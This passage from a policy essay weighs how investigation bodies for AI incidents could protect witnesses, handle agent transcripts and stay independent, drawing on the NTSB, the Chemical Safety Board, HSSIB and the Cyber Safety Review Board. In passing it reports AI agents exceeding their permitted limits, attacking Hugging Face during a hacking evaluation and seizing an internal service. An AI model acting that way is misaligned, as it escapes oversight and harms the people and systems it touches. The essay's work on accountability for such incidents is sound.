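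The designs differ most on the engineer's interview. The American rule doesn't keep it out of court, because that rule covers only the Board's conclusions, findings and recommendations. The English rule would keep it secret unless the High Court ordered otherwise. If neither the engineer nor the director mentioned the warning in court, the family might never learn of it. A judge might well order disclosure to prevent that loss.

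Was the engineer reckless? If the last 40 alerts had been false and the whole team closed them unread, the fault would lie mostly with the alert system. But she suspected this one was real, so it was more than an honest error. A colleague under the same threat might still have done the same. If she had known the agent was inside a clinic's system and had gone home, nearly everyone would call that reckless. The director's warning deserves the same scrutiny. The developer is badly placed to judge the engineer or the director, since blaming the engineer would draw attention away from the deadline.

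An engineer who gives evidence needs protection from her employer at least as much as from the family's lawyers. English law forbids HSSIB to name a witness without consent, but if the engineer was the only one on duty, everyone at the company would recognise her in the report. An AI statute should therefore forbid developers to dismiss or punish staff for what they tell investigators, and should let staff speak without the company's lawyer in the room.

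The company has a much weaker claim to protection. Walsh pointed out that patients usually sue the hospital organisation rather than individual staff, so keeping findings out of damages suits mainly protects the organisation. He suspected the government of wanting to save money on claims, which Morrish called "extremely cynical". Whatever the government's motive, Walsh's point about who benefits applies more strongly to a rich developer. Keeping evidence from the family would shift the cost of the accident onto them and reduce the developer's incentive to set a safer deadline.

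There is still a case for keeping the investigators' conclusions out of damages suits, as the American rules do. If a report could decide a billion-dollar suit, the company's lawyers would fight over every sentence of the draft, and investigators would spend years testifying. The family can hire its own expert to replace the investigators' opinion, but it can't easily replace the company's records, so the law should not protect those.

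### Whistleblowers and safe harbours

Walsh wanted stronger whistleblower laws instead of secrecy, and more power for the "freedom to speak up guardians", the people NHS staff can approach with concerns. Whistleblower laws protect people who report danger or wrongdoing, but they are less suited to someone answering questions about her own mistake. California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, though one patient's death is far below its threshold for a catastrophe. The engineer would probably need a separate rule that covers answers to investigators.

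A safe harbour, by contrast, usually protects the company. It gives legal protection to those who meet set conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly. GovAI recommends pilots, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit, refunded in stages if they participate in good faith.

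A pilot program could prevent anyone from using a developer's early report as an admission, while still letting victims sue and prove their case from the records. It could instead waive liability for the incident itself, but then a developer could avoid paying for serious harm by filing a form on time. The first option is much safer, and could perhaps be combined with lower regulatory fines for prompt reports. Aviation's waiver is a useful model because it excludes accidents. The AI program could likewise begin with near misses, which usually leave no victim to compensate.

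Such a pilot could also test whether protection makes developers more candid. Officials could offer the safe harbour to some developers first and compare how early, how often and in how much detail developers with and without it reported. They should check the reports against transcripts, because a developer might send more reports without admitting anything important.

### Should transcripts ever be protected?

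The argument from candour doesn't apply to an agent's transcript, because software records it automatically and a promise of confidentiality would not make it more complete. The transcript may also be the only direct evidence of what the agent did to the victim. If the law kept transcripts out of court, a developer that caused harm could withhold the proof.

Developers might respond to lawsuits by recording less, which is another reason for a legal duty to keep logs. Judges can protect private or dangerous details in transcripts by ordering redactions or limiting who may read them, as they do with confidential business records.

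Under the English Act, HSSIB can seize original documents, and whatever it holds becomes protected. If an AI investigation body with the same powers took a developer's only copy of a transcript, the victim would have to go to the High Court for it. A legislature that copied the Act should therefore require the developer to keep a copy and state that giving a record to investigators does not protect it from disclosure to anyone else.

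Under the English Act, people may withhold documents covered by legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. A developer that commissions its incident review through its lawyers might therefore be able to keep the analysis from both investigators and victims. It should still have to hand over the underlying logs, which existed before any lawyer asked for them.

When investigators rerun the model, they choose what to change and how to score the results, so their reruns are closer to opinion than to factual records. A court could exclude these reruns along with the report's conclusions, provided it gave the victim's experts supervised access to the model so they could do their own reruns.

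## How can an investigation body stay independent?

Witnesses will speak openly to investigators only if they trust that nobody can force the investigators to break a promise of confidentiality. Readers of the report need to trust that nobody pressured the investigators to soften it. Four groups might try to influence an AI investigation body: the company under investigation, the regulator, the government, and the small circle of AI experts it would have to recruit from. Many of these experts have worked for the same few developers, or may want to in future.

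All four can apply pressure through appointments, money, the scope of an investigation and control over publication.

| Independence from | Appointments | Money | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | It does not choose the investigators | It does not pay them | It cannot rule out questions | It can correct errors but not remove findings |
| The regulator | Its officials do not run the body | The body has its own budget | Investigators can examine the regulator's decisions | The regulator cannot edit the report |
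| The government of the day | Ministers cannot dismiss investigators over their findings | Ministers cannot answer a report with a budget cut | Ministers can request an investigation but not stop one | Ministers cannot delay a report |
| The expert circle | Investigators with recent ties to the company stand aside | Nobody on the team expects a job or grant from the company | People from other fields help choose the questions | People from other fields review the draft |

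OpenAI's terms for the METR and Redwood researchers failed most of the tests in the top row, although METR took no fee. Protecting a body from one group can weaken its protection from another. A public body has legal powers that no company can veto, but politicians grant those powers and provide its money. A body that hires nobody from the industry avoids old loyalties, but it needs the developer's engineers to explain the developer's records.

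### The Chemical Safety Board and the White House

The US Chemical Safety Board is well protected from companies and regulators but much less protected from the White House. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, and Congress votes on its funding every year. Members must have expertise in fields such as accident reconstruction and safety engineering (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts*). The Board has not had all five members since 2011, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026).

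The US Chemical Safety Board's worst leadership crisis came from inside. Rafael Moure-Eraso became chair in June 2010 and soon came into open conflict with colleagues. Beth Rosenberg, a member who left in 2014, told a House committee that the Board's leaders treated disagreement as disloyalty. At a public meeting in January 2015, Moure-Eraso and one other member outvoted the third to cancel a set of standing orders, and cancelling them gave the chair more power. Members of Congress demanded a change, and Moure-Eraso resigned that March under pressure from the White House.

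An audit the following year found low morale and an "investigative gap". Bermel (2016), in *Chemicals*, reported that the Board had investigated only one of 27 fatal chemical accidents in the year to September 2015. Bad management probably contributed to the gap but can't fully explain it, because the Board now has leaders with a much better reputation and still investigates only a small share of serious accidents.

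Someone has to be able to remove a chair who runs an agency badly, and few people would call Moure-Eraso's departure an attack on the Board's independence. The difficulty is allowing such removals without also allowing removal over an unwelcome finding. The Clean Air Act lets the president remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NTSB's statute has the same wording, and its members also serve five-year terms, but the White House dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025. CBS News reported that he was one of several Democratic members of independent agencies to be dismissed.

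A president can weaken the Chemical Safety Board without dismissing anyone, by leaving seats empty when members depart. Moure-Eraso's successor, Vanessa Allen Sutherland, resigned in 2018 with about two years left in her term, after the Trump administration had twice tried to close the Board. Yeager's *Chair of Chemical Safety Board to Step Down* reports that she gave no reason. By 2020 Katherine Lemos was the only member left. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board moving forward with 'quorum of one,' adds staff* quotes Lemos as seeing "no question" about the legality of running the Board alone. The inspector general now says that a single member could not approve reports or recommendations.

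The Chemical Safety Board has two remaining members, Steve Owens and Sylvia Johnson, whose terms both end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* (2026). If the president nominates nobody, the Board could soon have money and investigators but no one to approve their reports.

The Board's funding is also uncertain. In 2025 the White House proposed closing the Board by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicates work by the EPA and OSHA. In The Vindicator's *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*, former OSHA official Jordan Barab replied that those agencies mainly check whether a company broke existing rules, while the Board can look at fatigue, maintenance and management. The Texas City investigation supports his point, because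 the Board traced the explosion to staffing and spending decisions and OSHA did not.

The Chemical Safety Board had to take part in the attempt to abolish it by requesting no funding for fiscal 2026. The wording of that request probably came from the White House, according to experts cited in Environmental Health News' *White House proposal would shut down the nation's top chemical safety agency*. The Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* is again for $0. Although the Board controls what it publishes about refineries, it apparently doesn't control what it publishes about its own future.

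Congress has kept the Board operating by funding it throughout Trump's first term and providing $14 million in January 2026 (King & Spalding, *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget*, 2026). A House bill would cut this to $8 million for fiscal 2027, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats (*Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*). In early December 2026, the Board was apparently operating under a stopgap funding law that runs out on 11 December (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

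Despite the threat, the Board has continued to criticize the administration and publish investigations. In 2026 Owens and Johnson publicly opposed the administration's plan to weaken rules on preventing chemical disasters, calling it "a significant step backwards", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy*. The Associated Press' *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2* (2026) describes the Board's final report, published that August, on an explosion that had killed two people at a Pennsylvania steel plant a year earlier. However, the Board reports that although it filled several critical posts in fiscal 2025, a federal hiring freeze significantly limited its ability to fill others and affected its capacity to investigate.

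The chemical industry has helped defend the Board that investigates it. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, lobbied the White House and Congress to keep the Board. In 2020 the council had also wanted all five seats filled, as Claims Journal (2020) reported. The Texas City report makes it hard to believe that the Board won this support by being too gentle. More likely, companies support it because they can learn from a competitor's explosion and because recommendations are easier to accept than regulations. AI developers might come to see an investigation body the same way, but a new body could not count on their support in its first budget fight.

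### The plan to merge England's hospital investigators

In England, HSSIB nearly lost its independence from the regulator. Penny Dash's July 2025 review of patient safety organisations recommended moving HSSIB's functions into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the health care regulator. The government put the transfer in its Health Bill, less than three years after HSSIB became a statutory body.

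Supporters of the merger had a reasonable case. The review was meant to coordinate the many organisations in the field, and a group led by HSSIB's own chief executive had already warned that the NHS received more recommendations than it could handle. A single organisation could compare its inspectors' and investigators' findings and enforce standards, whereas HSSIB can only advise. The government also promised to keep the legal safe space for witnesses.

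Patient safety managers who discussed the plan were concerned that a regulator that also investigates has a conflict of interest and that staff may be less open with it, according to a summary by Patient Safety Learning. They also doubted that the safe space would last inside the CQC, or that nurses and doctors would trust it even if it did. Carl Macrae, Bernard Jenkin MP and a parliamentary group on patient safety raised similar concerns.

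The conflict of interest is a stronger objection to the merger than the loss of candour, because nobody has shown how much candour the safe space produces, and so how much a merger would destroy. An investigator of a ward where patients came to harm will often have to ask whether the CQC's inspectors should have noticed, and inside the CQC that would mean questioning colleagues. This was a practical worry, because Dash's 2024 review of the CQC had found serious failings in how it inspected and rated services.

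The government could have tested the idea first by studying the maternity investigators who moved from HSSIB's predecessor to the CQC in 2023. It could have compared how openly staff spoke to them before and after the move, and how often their reports criticised the regulator. There seems to be no such comparison.

The House of Commons finished with the bill in early September 2026, and the House of Lords first debated it on 13 October. The following week ministers dropped the transfer. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) recorded on 22 October that the latest proposals preserved "HSSIB's current status in legislation". The Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) shows that the bill was at committee stage in the Lords at the end of October.

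HSSIB is still exposed to government influence. The health secretary, who answers to Parliament for the NHS, also appoints HSSIB's chair, funds it and can direct it to investigate a subject. A minister could use this power to fill a small body's schedule and leave no time for investigations that would embarrass the government, though the secretary's order to investigate mental health wards did produce useful reports.

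### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US Cyber Safety Review Board had very little formal independence, but it produced a harshly critical report on a technology company. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security, had a senior department official as its chair, and could not issue subpoenas. Its other members worked part time and came from government agencies and from companies, including Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks.

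Officials also controlled what the board investigated. Biden's order told it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but the administration had it review a flaw in widely used free software instead, and it never investigated SolarWinds. An independent board could have insisted on doing so.

Its third review concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. In April 2024 the board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It also reported that Microsoft had left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for months and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

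Microsoft cooperated, but it might not have if the victims had been less important. The US government was a large customer and its own officials' email was at stake, so it had leverage over Microsoft that the board did not have by law. A similar panel investigating an attack on a small company such as Hugging Face would have had less leverage.

The members from industry brought recent knowledge of how attackers operate and how cloud companies store keys, but several of their employers competed with Microsoft. The board's usual deputy chair was a Google executive, so someone else filled that role for the Microsoft review. This kind of recusal works for a board of about fifteen people reviewing one company. It would be harder in AI, where almost every suitable expert might have a tie to the developer or to one of its three or four main rivals.

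In January 2025, on the first day of the new Trump administration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. The order covered all the department's advisory committees, so officials probably weren't targeting that investigation in particular, but they did stop it. The department had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law, and Congress had not done so. If it had, the administration would have needed new legislation to abolish the board, although it could still have left the seats empty. The review board proposed in a bipartisan bill in November 2026 would have this legal protection.

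### When the manufacturer helps to investigate

The NTSB lets companies it may later blame take part in its investigations. Under this "party system", the NTSB invites organisations whose staff, products or activities were involved in an accident, if they can contribute technical specialists. After an airliner crash, the parties usually include the manufacturer, the engine maker, the airline and the pilots' union. The FAA always takes part. The NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages.

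NTSB specialists lead groups on subjects such as engines, flight recorders or maintenance. Engineers from the parties join the groups, examine the wreckage and help establish the facts. These engineers must follow the NTSB's directions and may not release information without its permission. Each party can later submit its own view of the cause, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the Board's members vote on it.

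The case for this arrangement is strong. An agency with a few hundred employees can't keep an expert on every aircraft part, and the people who designed a part can often see at once what is wrong with it. A manufacturer that learns of a defect in the first week can also start warning airlines that week.

The parties also check one another. In 1994 a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people aboard. Boeing argued that the evidence pointed more towards the crew than the aircraft, while the airline and the pilots' union argued that the rudder had malfunctioned. After more than four years, the NTSB concluded that a valve had probably jammed and moved the rudder the opposite way to the pilots' command. Boeing's engineers had helped throughout the investigation, but the company still lost the argument, partly because other parties had the expertise and the motive to challenge its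 account.

The objection to the system is that a manufacturer gets early access to evidence that may later be used to sue it, while the families of the dead get none. At the end of the 1990s, reviewers from RAND, a research institute, told the NTSB that this conflict of interest was built into the system and advised it to make more use of outside experts. Manufacturers that take part don't always cooperate, either. Two months after the door plug blew out over Oregon in January 2024, the NTSB's chairwoman told senators that Boeing still had not given investigators the names of the workers who dealt with such doors. Boeing supplied them soon afterwards, but that June it briefed reporters on the investigation without permission, and the NTSB cut off its access to investigative information.

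An AI investigation body would need developers' help at least as much as the NTSB needs Boeing's. In the METR investigation, only OpenAI's staff knew how its internal services fitted together and could say quickly which of several logs was complete. But OpenAI also ran the inquiry, and the outsiders took part at its invitation. Under a party system like the NTSB's, investigators would lead and could remove the developer's engineers from the inquiry.

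Whether the parties would check one another depends on the incident. The parties to an investigation of the Hugging Face attack could have included OpenAI, Hugging Face and the creators of ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation. Hugging Face could have compared OpenAI's timeline with its own logs, and ExploitGym's creators might have disputed how far the unsolvable tasks were to blame. In the invented dosing-tool case, the hospital, the vendor and the developer would each have reason to check the others' accounts. But when agents misbehave entirely within one developer's systems, that developer may be the only party, and the investigation would then lack scrutiny from other parties, which is aviation's main protection against a persuasive manufacturer.

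Investigators could partly replace the developer's technical help by asking engineers from a rival company, though these engineers would learn trade secrets and might be too eager to find fault. University researchers would be a safer choice but often have little experience with systems this large. Investigators who can rerun the model could also test some of the developer's explanations themselves. They would still depend on the developer for information about its staff and internal systems, so they should take statements from managers without the company's representatives in the room.

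### Where could an AI investigation body belong?

Proposals and precedents suggest five possible homes.

| Home | From the company | From the regulator | From the government | From the expert circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | Strong, if it has subpoenas and its own budget | Strong | Weak to moderate | Weak at first |
| Unit in an AI security institute | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
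| Branch of a regulator | Strong | None | Depends on the regulator | Weak |
| Contracted nonprofit | Strong only if the developer is not the client | Strong, unless the regulator is the client | Moderate | Very weak |
| International panel | Weak without a treaty | Strong | Moderate | Moderate |

Dixon and Frase proposed a new agency, and Senator Markey's bill would create one. The bill's limit on seats for each party should stop one president from filling the board with allies, but the Chemical Safety Board's history suggests that empty seats are the greater danger. The law could let members stay until their successors arrive and allow senior staff to publish a finished report when too few members remain to vote. It could also fund the agency for several years at a time, or through a fee on developers at a rate fixed in the statute. Developers would then be paying their own investigators,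 but the fixed rate would prevent them from paying less after a harsh report.

An institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could start work soonest because it already has people who can test advanced models. But it has two conflicts of interest. Developers give it access to unreleased models largely by agreement, so it might hesitate to accuse a company whose next model it wants to test. It also runs tests that can go wrong. AISI had enabled internet access for the exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 acted outside its permitted limits, so an investigation unit inside AISI would have had to investigate its own employer. Ministers could also close such a unit without asking Parliament, because AISI belongs to a government department.

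Investigators placed inside a regulator would have its money, legal powers and list of companies, but they might also have to investigate its decisions. The EU's AI Office can already demand information and request access to models, but a serious incident could be caused partly by the Office's own choices, such as accepting a developer's risk assessment or not following up a warning. The same would apply to the regulators proposed in Congress, especially one that had approved the model for release. Careful drafting can reduce this conflict, for example by giving the chief investigator a separate budget and the right to publish. Congress tried a version of this with the early NTSB and abandoned it after eight years.

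A nonprofit's independence depends more on who hires it than on how good its staff are. METR's researchers were plainly capable and were candid about the limits of their report, but the developers set the terms. If a public authority hired METR and passed on its legal right to the records, the same researchers could investigate without an invitation from developers, though they might still need developers' goodwill for their other research. The nonprofit would also have reason to please the authority so that its contract would be renewed. Private donors could reduce that dependence, but some of the wealthiest donors interested in AI safety hold shares in AI companies or have close friends there.

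An international panel could draw on experts from countries without a large AI industry, and no single government could dismiss it. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, but it assesses research and cannot enter a company's offices. Aviation offers a more practical precedent. When a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost almost 200 citizens. A country without AI investigators could ask another country's body to investigate on its behalf. This would help little if the evidence was in California and no American law required the developer to hand it over.

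Recruitment would be a problem in all five homes. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Neither career is evidence of bias. Someone who has worked for a developer will ask better questions about how it operates, but may also accept as normal a practice that would astonish an outsider, such as restarting a test three days after agents had taken control of an internal service. HSSIB's predecessor benefited from investigators who had never worked in a hospital. An AI body could pair each specialist with someone who had investigated refineries or air crashes, and publish every investigator's past employers, grants and shareholdings with the report.
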